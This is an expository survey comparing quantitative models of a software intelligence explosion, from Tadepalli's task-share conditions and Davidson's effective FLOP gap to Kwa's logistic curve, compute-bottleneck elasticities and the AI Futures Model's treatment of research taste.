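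R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula holds until AI can do so many tasks that people are better off working on some of those tasks too, after which R is L + X. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily extra output on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, so tasks complement each other and neglecting some limits what work on the others contributes.

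When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/R = α²/X + (1−α)²/L. With 1,000 human researchers, research output in human researchers is:

| AI labour (X) | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 55,000 |
| Unlimited | 4,000 | 100,000 |

Raising the supply of AI labour from 10,000 to infinity increases research output by only 10% if AI can do half the tasks, but multiplies it by nine if AI can do 90% of them. With only 10,000 AI researchers, raising α, the share of tasks AI can do, from 50% to 90% triples output, and no value of α could push output above 11,000.

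In Tadepalli's model a software intelligence explosion therefore requires two conditions. As A rises, AI labour grows in proportion to A^η and the share of human-only tasks shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Growth accelerates without end if and only if

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

He calls the first ratio (r measured on inference efficiency) the efficiency returns and the second the capability returns. The capability returns count doublings of the most research possible with unlimited AI labour, which is 4,000 or 100,000 in the table.

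In the long run, the smaller ratio determines whether growth speeds up. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that only humans can do become the bottleneck, which economists call a Baumol effect. If only capability improves fast enough, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

### Measuring the two returns

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a rate of 0.86 in natural logarithms. His growth rate for efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates. The fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond gets half the weight, and pretraining efficiency, image recognition and the part of pretraining progress that does not depend on scale get a sixth each. The average is 0.92, so efficiency returns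 are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

This result is close to 1 partly because of how he combined the evidence. The GPQA Diamond estimate, the only one of the four that measures inference, is 1.17 and would give returns of 1.36 by itself. The scale-independent part of pretraining progress is 0.09 a year and would give 0.1. The result also depends on how research effort is measured. Counting experiment compute as an input would raise the growth rate of research effort to 1.15 and lower the returns to 0.8. Using the number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grows by 23% a year, would raise the returns above 4.

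To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the share of human-only tasks is shrinking, but nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. He infers the rate from METR's time horizon. He assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a person, and that AI can do every research task up to its horizon and none beyond it. He also assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length reduces the share of tasks at least that long by the same proportion. In his baseline fit, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for people.

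Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The capability returns come to 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the limit that human-only tasks place on research by about 11, although doubling the limit would be enough.

The weakest inputs are the distribution of task lengths and σ. The baseline fit uses only the 15 METR tasks with measured human times longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Tadepalli says no estimate of σ exists for AI research, so he takes 0.61 from an economic model of automation. If σ were 0, meaning extra output on one task could not make up for a shortfall on another, the capability returns would also be about 1.4. With both changes, they would be about 0.5, and the condition would fail.

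Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its range 200,000 times:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
| Neither met | 7% |

He stresses that 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. This ranking also depends on the assumptions about task length, since a much lower capability return would make capability the bottleneck.

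### Quality within a task

In Tadepalli's model, no number of cheap copies can make up for missing capability on tasks that AI can't do at all. But on tasks it can do, he still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, assuming that an AI that does a task outstandingly well is equivalent to one that does it adequately at low cost. He also counts better work at the same cost as an efficiency gain. He concedes that his criticism of the standard model therefore applies to his own too, though he finds the assumption easier to accept for one task than for AI research as a whole.

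How much the concession matters depends on the task. For routine bug fixes, a cheap AI that needs several attempts may be nearly as useful as an expensive one that succeeds at once, because tests show which attempt worked. But when a company chooses between research directions, it may not learn for months which choice was good. If choosing a direction is among the tasks AI can do, then in the model enough adequate choices can replace an outstanding one, much as enough first-year students would replace Radford.

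Tadepalli defines efficiency to include better work on tasks that AI can already do, but his evidence for it, the falling cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score, captures only cheaper work of the same quality. His estimate of efficiency returns could therefore be too low if AI researchers improve mainly by making better choices. His model would count an AI that surpassed the best people at choosing research directions only as a more efficient worker on that task, so, as he notes, it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

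## How models turn effective compute into research output

A takeoff model in which AI researchers become better, not just cheaper, needs a *capability mapping*, a function that turns effective compute into what an AI system can do, especially its research output. Some modelers write it as a curve that gives the share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. Others use only the slope of that curve at today's level.

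### A compute requirement for each share of tasks

In Davidson's model, AI can readily do a given share of cognitive tasks once the largest training run reaches a certain amount of effective compute. ("Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made this a priority.) Davidson splits physical compute into the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars spent:

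effective compute of the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 methods, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would require 10^32 FLOP and AI that can do all of them would require 10^36. He calls this factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, the *effective FLOP gap*. He admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI could reach a lower threshold of 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by a higher one of 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

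The length of a takeoff is the gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross, which was Davidson's rough estimate before counting help from AI. A more careful model of human investment raised the estimate to about 12 years, and adding AI's contribution to research and the economy cut it to about five. When he drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

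If AI takes over 20% of research tasks at negligible cost, the people who did them can move to the other 80%, so each remaining task gets 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many people. At 90%, each gets ten times as many. How much this speeds up research depends on how well tasks substitute for one another, as in Tadepalli's model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has three calculations of this kind, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research.

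Davidson illustrates the mapping with a picture by Hans Moravec, in which rising water floods a landscape of human tasks, the low ground first and the peaks last. The water has a single level, which is a strong assumption. It implies that two systems trained with the same effective compute can do the same tasks, even if one company concentrated on code and the other on images. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson lists as limitations that the model equates capability with compute times the quality of algorithms and that it leaves out data.

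### Where the four orders of magnitude come from

Nobody has measured the gap directly. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates it from indirect evidence and rates how much weight each kind deserves:

| Evidence | Suggested gap (orders of magnitude) | Weight, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Some kinds of task need far more compute than others | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Progress with compute on one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
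| Some tasks need much longer training examples | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability across animal species | About 3 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The first row relies partly on an extrapolation of GPT models' benchmark scores, in which the last benchmark to pass 90% takes four to five orders of magnitude more compute than the first. Davidson cut this gap to three orders of magnitude because newer training recipes need less compute for the same gain, then added two because paid work varies more than benchmarks do.

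The row on IQ is the most revealing, because the model's equations leave intelligence out. Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points, and he assumes that a 10% larger AI model gains as much. A tenfold larger model is about 24 successive increases of 10%, or roughly 110 points. Training it takes about 100 times the compute, because it also needs ten times as much text. So 100 times the compute would take a system from an IQ of 45, which he guesses is too low for 20% of tasks, to 155, enough for nearly all of them. Davidson himself notes the main weakness of this estimate, which is that AI's abilities don't rise together as the calculation requires. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, but someone with an IQ of 45 can't do so mentally.

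The last row is an argument about workplaces. Suppose AI masters 100 small tasks one by one, each job needs 90 of them, and a company can't usefully hand over part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. AI would then contribute almost nothing until it had mastered most of the tasks, and soon afterwards it could do nearly every job.

Davidson's weighted guess for the gap is about four orders of magnitude, but he wouldn't be surprised by one or eight. If effective compute grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, as his slides suggest for this period, a gap of one gives a takeoff of nine months and a gap of eight gives six years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* calls the considerations behind the estimate "hand-wavy". Davidson lowers his guess to two or three if AI that can do everything needs only 10^30 FLOP, because a lower total leaves less room for a gap.

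### A curve with eight parameters

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a mapping for AI research alone, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He started from the AI Futures model, which has 33 parameters, and reduced it to eight. If E is effective compute, the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do is

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half/E)^v)

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly the share rises. Plotted against the logarithm of E, the share follows an S-shaped logistic curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa chose this curve because it is the simplest one between 0 and 1, and because he expects that once AI does more than half the work, each gain in capability will automate a constant proportion of what remains.

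People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so L researchers are as productive as L/(1−f) would be without AI. Software efficiency A then grows according to

dA/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

where C is physical compute, and α and ζ are the elasticities of progress with respect to labour and compute. Kwa took the inputs from other models and from asking around:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
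| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25 to 50% |
| Labour's part of the two elasticities, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the two elasticities, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
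| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The effective compute needed for automation varies greatly across the range for 1/v. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and 67 times as much if it is 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% takes about a thousand times as much if 1/v is 1.5, and 240 million times as much if it is 4.2. Going from 20% to 99% takes between 3.9 and 10.9 orders of magnitude more. Davidson's best guess for the whole economy, four orders of magnitude, is at the fast end of Kwa's range for AI research, although Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

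In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032, and research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The two key uncertainties Kwa names are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI automates. He doubts that anyone can test that relationship against the past, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

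With Kwa's parameter ranges, software progress in METR's model can't accelerate unless inputs grow. Kwa attributes this to the logistic curve and the lack of a separate term for research taste, but in the equations it depends on the parameter values. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, 1/(1−f) is close to (E/E_half)^v. With fixed chips and staff, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(αv−β), so progress accelerates if αv is greater than β. This is the condition λη/β > 1 again, with α in place of λ and v in place of η. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. With v = 1, α = 0.35 and β = 0.3, progress would accelerate even though AI never did all the research.

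Kwa also leaves out the feedback through the wider economy that Davidson models. GATE, Epoch AI's variant of Davidson's approach, includes it.

### Three slopes instead of a curve

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a curve. They follow a small improvement in software efficiency around the loop in three steps:

1. Efficiency to capability: 1% more efficiency raises capability by ε₁%.
2. Capability to research effort: 1% more capability raises research effort by ε₂%.
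3. Research effort to efficiency: 1% more cumulative research effort raises efficiency by r%.

The loop accelerates if r × ε₁ × ε₂ > 1. Tadepalli's η, the response of AI research labour to efficiency, corresponds to ε₁ × ε₂.

The split introduces capability, which has no natural unit, but the unit cancels when ε₁ and ε₂ are multiplied. In Epoch AI's data, ε₁ is about 6.5 if capability is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If capability were instead the exponential of one tenth of the index, a given improvement in AI would be a tenth as large in percentage terms, so ε₁ would fall to about 0.65. The same change in research effort would correspond to a tenth of the percentage change in capability, so ε₂ would be ten times as large. The product ε₁ × ε₂ is the percentage change in research effort per 1% change in efficiency, and capability doesn't appear in it. Any other measure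 that rises smoothly with capability gives the same product, which avoids Ord's objection that capability scales don't show how far apart systems are.

The cancellation still requires both slopes to describe the same kind of improvement. Suppose a one-point gain on the index raises research effort by 5% if it comes from a larger training run and by 20% if it comes from extra training on code. A forecaster who estimates ε₁ from larger runs and ε₂ from coding models would then multiply slopes for two different kinds of improvement. A single measure of capability prevents this error only if models with equal scores are equally useful for research.

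Cunningham and colleagues say it "may be possible" to measure the second slope without fully understanding AI capabilities. The condition depends only on the slope at the current point, not on the full function that combines people, AI and experiments into progress. That function depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI differs from people, which are both poorly understood. To estimate the slope, an AI company could give some teams a new model and others the previous one, then compare how much research they finish. But Cunningham and colleagues also call this slope the hardest of the three to measure, and write that measuring it requires a scientific understanding of AI capabilities that barely exists yet. An experiment could give the slope for today's models, but that understanding is needed to explain why the slope has that value and whether it will last.

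### The threshold of 15%

With r at 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the condition becomes

1 × 6.5 × ε₂ > 1, so ε₂ > 0.15

Their threshold of 15% more research effort per point on the index comes from this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

Their estimate of 9% a point covers the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Until then, studies had found no conclusive benefit to engineers. At that rate, the product of the three slopes is about 0.56. With λ and β both equal to 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 36% longer than the one before. If AI didn't help with research at all, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

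The true figure may be well below 9%, because people's work is only one input to research. If salaries make up a third of research costs, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

Spending shares also suggest a low figure. If better AI counts as extra researchers, ε₂ equals an exponent γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. Because γ is measured against the exponential of the index, it has to be multiplied by 6.5 before it is multiplied by r. After that conversion, a doubling of training efficiency is worth about one to two doublings of researchers. Even at the higher γ, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold.

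But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. So the average doesn't show whether the gain per point for the latest models is above the threshold.

### Extending a local slope

Even a reliable estimate of the product above 1 would establish acceleration only at the current level of technology. Extending that conclusion over many doublings requires all three slopes to stay constant, or changes in them to offset each other. For ε₁, Cunningham and colleagues cite the nearly linear relationship between the index and the logarithm of training compute. For r, they use a ratio of growth rates that equals the return to research only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, and they don't expect steady growth to continue once AI speeds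 up research.

The second slope is the least certain. It can rise as AI learns to do more of the work, and fall when people, experiments or data become scarce. An experiment by METR suggests that the value of extra AI labour can fall quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but the gains roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Interviews with contributors to the same project suggest that when people do the work, each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500. A forecaster who extrapolated from the agents' early results would greatly overestimate what a large budget could achieve.

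Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop through cheaper AI researchers is currently weak, but it could add to the loop through better AI researchers. In the simplest case, where β is 1 and each kind of efficiency helps research on both kinds equally, the strengths of the two loops add together. If better AI contributes 0.56, as in the estimate above, progress accelerates once cheaper AI contributes more than 0.44, even though neither loop would be enough alone.

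### Research skill without the rest

Cunningham and colleagues call capabilities *narrow* if they help improve algorithms and *broad* if they raise output in the wider economy. When chips and people are fixed, only narrow capabilities drive the loop, so forecasters have to estimate ε₁ and ε₂ for those capabilities alone. An AI that became much better at research but no better at law or medicine could still drive the loop.

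Growth in broad capabilities may then slow down while algorithmic progress speeds up. Suppose narrow capabilities make the growth rate of efficiency rise as A^0.2, while the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities weakens as A^(−0.3), perhaps because useful data for other fields run short. Broad capabilities then grow at a rate proportional to A^0.2 × A^(−0.3) = A^(−0.1). After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate of efficiency is 58% higher and that of broad capabilities is 21% lower.

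Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible partly because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They admit the clean division is a strong simplification. An AI that only optimises benchmarks might also discover methods that learn from far less data, and progress would then spread to other fields. But it might lack the vision or taste needed for major breakthroughs, in which case its progress would stay narrow.

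Separating research skill from other abilities means that a software feedback loop requires less of intelligence, because only research skill has to be usable for improving itself. Good's conclusion still requires the other abilities to rise too. Broad capabilities also matter again once compute can grow, because they help AI companies earn the revenue that pays for chips.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

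A capable AI researcher still needs chips to test ideas. Whether more AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of experiment compute depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between the two. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. The table shows what happens to research effort if labour grows a thousandfold while experiment compute stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight. The last column restates Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion in the notation of Jones's equation:

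| σ | Growth in research effort | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold | λ > β |
| 1 | 32-fold | λ/2 > β |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | β < 0 |
| 0 | None | β < 0 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

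The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If companies minimise costs, their responses to prices can be used to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. A company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. In the first specification, a 1% rise in that relative price was associated with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee. This gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which means the two inputs are good substitutes.

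In the second specification, the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour without extra experiments would add nothing. The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages as models grew.

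Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either specification. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the result, and it did. The data are also weak, because staff numbers include people who do no research and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

Research compute is the least reliable variable. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. Because the ratio is fixed, the data also contain no separate information on research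 compute. The estimate in the second specification therefore in effect measures how staff numbers vary with prices at a given level of training compute, which is weak evidence that experiments can't be replaced.

Whitfill and Wu also include a factor x for how well small tests predict large-scale results. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. They hold x constant, but AI researchers might improve it. If x doubled whenever software efficiency doubled, useful experiments would grow as fast as AI labour, and the condition for an explosion would return to λ > β even if σ were zero.

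## Research taste as a second variable

A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments an AI company can run, but not how much it learns from each one. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tracks this separately as *research taste*, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. It measures taste by the value gained per experiment. Suppose two teams can each run 100 experiments a year, and the first finds 10 improvements while the second finds 30 of the same size. The second team has three times as much taste. Hiring programmers wouldn't help the first team catch up, because its chips can't run more than 100 experiments.

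### Why taste and not efficiency

The argument that taste would be the main driver of a software intelligence explosion dates back to *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses the best people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if AI made coding about 100 times as fast, research would go only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. But choosing experiments N times as valuable makes progress N times as fast, however slow the other steps are.

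The speedup from better research taste depends on how far taste can improve beyond that of today's researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with taste alone accounting for 3.25 times. They see no sign that taste levels off near the top of the human range, and guess that AI could eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times better than the best people. They call their reasoning about this ceiling highly speculative, and a survey of eight friends is weak evidence for the rest.

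They also think that estimates based on efficiency miss the largest gains, because old methods might never match new ones, however much compute they had. For example, they think the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would still lose to the best chess programs after studying for billions of years. They therefore consider Davidson and Houlden's doubling of r too small a correction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* adds that Davidson and Houlden's unit, the number of parallel workers, is much less natural than the quality of taste.

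### Coding, experiments and taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, has three stages:

1. AI learns to code well enough to replace a company's whole coding staff. The model calls this milestone the Automated Coder, and dates it by extrapolating METR's time horizon.
2. AI's research taste rises to match the best human researcher's. At that point AI can do all AI research.
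3. AI researchers improve their successors until progress reaches the limits of intelligence or slows for lack of compute.

The same equations apply throughout. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* who had talked to its developers summarised them. Coding labour combines people and AI across many tasks, and the share of tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The model then takes roughly the square root of total coding labour, because programmers who work in parallel get in one another's way, so four times the labour counts as twice as much. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine X, the rate at which the company gets through experiments. Taste T multiplies that rate, and Jones's equation turns the result into software efficiency A:

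dA/dt = T · X · A^(1−β)

The elasticity of substitution between coding labour and experiment compute is about 0.87, so extra programmers can only partly make up for scarce chips. In the model, even unlimited coding labour speeds up research by a finite factor, for which the developers' 90% interval is 2 to 201. Taste has no such ceiling in the equation, although a separate cap represents the limits of intelligence.

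The scale for taste comes from people. The median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has 3.7. Taste grows by the same factor with each standard deviation, so

T = 3.7^(s/3.1)

where s is the number of standard deviations above the median. Each one multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. For an AI system, s rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which makes T a power of effective compute:

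T = constant × E^m

Here m is the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute.

The model replaces researchers with AI systems that have better taste, then averages taste over the resulting staff. By the formula, an AI with the median researcher's taste raises the average by only about 12%, because it improves on just the weaker half. An AI at the 99.9th percentile raises the average 3.4-fold.

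The slope that links s to effective compute is among the parameters that most affect how long the later stages take. The developers estimated it from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. This estimate relies on analogy, and taste could improve more slowly than skills that are easier to practise and score. The developers say that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

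### The condition for a taste-only singularity

Suppose AI does all the research, while coding labour and compute stay fixed. X is then constant, and T is proportional to A^m, so

growth rate of A = constant × A^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, which the developers call a *taste-only singularity*. This condition is the same as λη/β > 1 from the efficiency models, with λ equal to 1 and m in place of η. The model caps taste, so nothing reaches infinity despite the name.

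Research speed is proportional to T here, so it doubles each time A doubles 1/m times. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median parameters, this factor is 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last and taste alone doesn't produce an explosion.

Results vary widely between simulations. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters, successive doublings get faster. Many of the others still reach superintelligence quickly, because compute keeps growing and better coding also helps. In the median simulation, AI takes five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate is two years and Kokotajlo's is a year and a half, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

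### How the estimate has changed since *AI 2027*

The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* had no equation for taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next with fixed compute, then divided by how much AI would speed them up:

| Step | Years for people alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end of step | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
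| Best human coder to best human researcher | 4 (15% chance of none) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Best human researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Research taste affects the estimated speed-up because a superintelligent researcher is defined as exceeding the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. In the survey, one such gap in taste multiplied the speed-up by 3.25, so two gaps multiply it by about 10, from 25 to 250.

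The 19 years come from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an AI equal to the median researcher would take 10 years of cumulative human research, and an AI equal to the best would take 5 more. Going from 10 years to 15 is 0.58 doublings of effort. They assumed this would give a fivefold speed-up, or 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. The next gap is twice as large, so it needs twice as many doublings of effort, which takes the total from 15 years to about 34, or 19 more. If the first gap had taken 10 years instead of 5, r would be 2.3 and the next gap would take 60 years. Their 80% interval for the first gap was 1 to 25 years, so the result mostly reflects an intuition about how hard it is to get from ordinary to outstanding research skill.

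In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of research speed took about two thirds as long as the one before, whereas in the new model each takes 20% longer than the one before. Only 17% of the new model's simulations are at least as aggressive as the old model. The developers attribute most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly research taste improves. The new model also allows compute to grow, which offsets some of the slowdown.

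Their forecasts moved back towards faster progress in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-author Brendan Halstead published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise two of his parameters and influenced Halstead's. The last column below scales Lifland's earlier m to the new values and keeps β at 0.315:

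| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste (median = 1) | Each doubling of research speed, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 11% shorter |

All three use the same equations, yet modest differences in two guesses put them on opposite sides of the threshold. (The comparison is approximate, because their estimates of β may differ too.)

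The August version also accounts for the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms can help with research. This training time sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, and it makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### One number for taste

Making research taste a separate variable lets a model represent a better AI researcher without treating it as equivalent to some number of worse ones. With fixed chips, the limit on experiments constrains the gains from adding copies but not the gains from better taste.

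The effect of research taste depends heavily on how a model defines it. In an earlier simulation, *Pseudocode for the model*, taste is the number of ideas a team considers before choosing one. A team with taste T draws T experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the one with the best expected gain for the working time it needs. Taste defined this way has diminishing returns. With random draws, a team with a taste of 1 typically runs an experiment at the 50th percentile of the pool, a team with 4 runs one at the 84th, a team with 16 at the 96th and a team with 64 at the 99th. The AI Futures Model instead assumes that doubling taste doubles the value of an experiment at every level up to the cap, which requires a supply of much better experiments for a good enough researcher to find.

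Taste is still a single number, and its scale becomes hard to interpret above the human range. The model defines a superintelligent researcher as about nine standard deviations above the median, which makes its experiments roughly 50 times as valuable. No person has ever been that far above the median, and the commenter who summarised the equations had no idea whether such a person would really find ideas that much better.

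Effective compute also determines taste completely, so two AI systems with equal effective compute have equal taste, whatever they were trained to do. With compute and coding fixed, more taste raises software efficiency, and more efficiency raises taste. Taste is therefore a fully self-applicable scalar, although it covers a much narrower ability than Good's intelligence. The model's developers also have doubts about using effective compute as the input. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

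The developers defend the simplification mainly on practical grounds. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in 2025 that they reduced differences between AI systems, including differences in the kind of research each would pursue, to "a single dimension for simplicity". In the discussion of the December model, its developers said that a more faithful version would have to give every person and AI system its own budget of experiments, which would be complicated. They acknowledge that they don't model how human and AI taste might complement each other. They also asked 12 people how taste varies among researchers, and the answers fitted the exponential scale well, though they advise treating that result with great caution. Even a much larger survey would provide evidence only about the shape of the scale within the human range, not about whether one scale is enough.

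### Taste as several skills

Taste could instead be treated as several skills. *You Can't Skip Exploration* divides research into throughput (how many experiments a team runs), modelling efficiency (how much it learns from a given result) and exploration quality (how well it chooses what to try), and counts taste only under exploration quality. The AI Futures Project's definition of taste also includes learning from results, so it merges two abilities that could improve at different rates.

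Taste may also be specific to a field. Researchers get much of it from seeing which experiments worked, and a good sense for optimisers may help little with training data. TASTE is a benchmark that tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. In a discussion titled *TASTE*, one of its developers also distinguishes between safety and capabilities research, and between research whose results are easy to verify and research whose results are hard to verify. The developer expects people to build benchmarks for easily verified research by default, and models to improve on them.

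The difference could change a forecast substantially. Suppose AI's taste rises 16-fold in research that it can check within hours, but only 2-fold in research that takes months to check. If progress needs equal amounts of both and neither can replace the other, overall taste rises by 2/(1/16 + 1/2), or about 3.6-fold. A forecaster who tested only quickly checked research would estimate 16-fold. A company could come close to 16-fold by moving all its work to quickly checked research, but only until the good ideas there ran out.

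### Evidence on AI's research judgement

Benchmark designers have to decide what counts as good taste, and each choice leaves something out. *TastyBench* tests whether a model can predict which approaches will prove useful before anyone tries them. It ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, assuming that useful results get cited sooner. But famous authors and fashionable topics also attract citations. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark instead uses the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers and keeps only the cases where they agree. A model with better taste than the researchers would therefore lose marks wherever it rightly disagreed with them. The benchmark also excludes contested choices, where good taste may matter most.

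Predictions of actual results avoid this problem. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work, citing a 2025 paper by Wen, Si and colleagues. They also say that AI is sometimes better at judging which next steps are worth taking, citing Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* concluded from Wen's paper and two others that, with suitable scaffolding or fine-tuning, even models from about 2024 roughly matched a machine learning PhD student at a top institution. Both kinds of test give the AI options to judge, but a researcher also has to come up with them.

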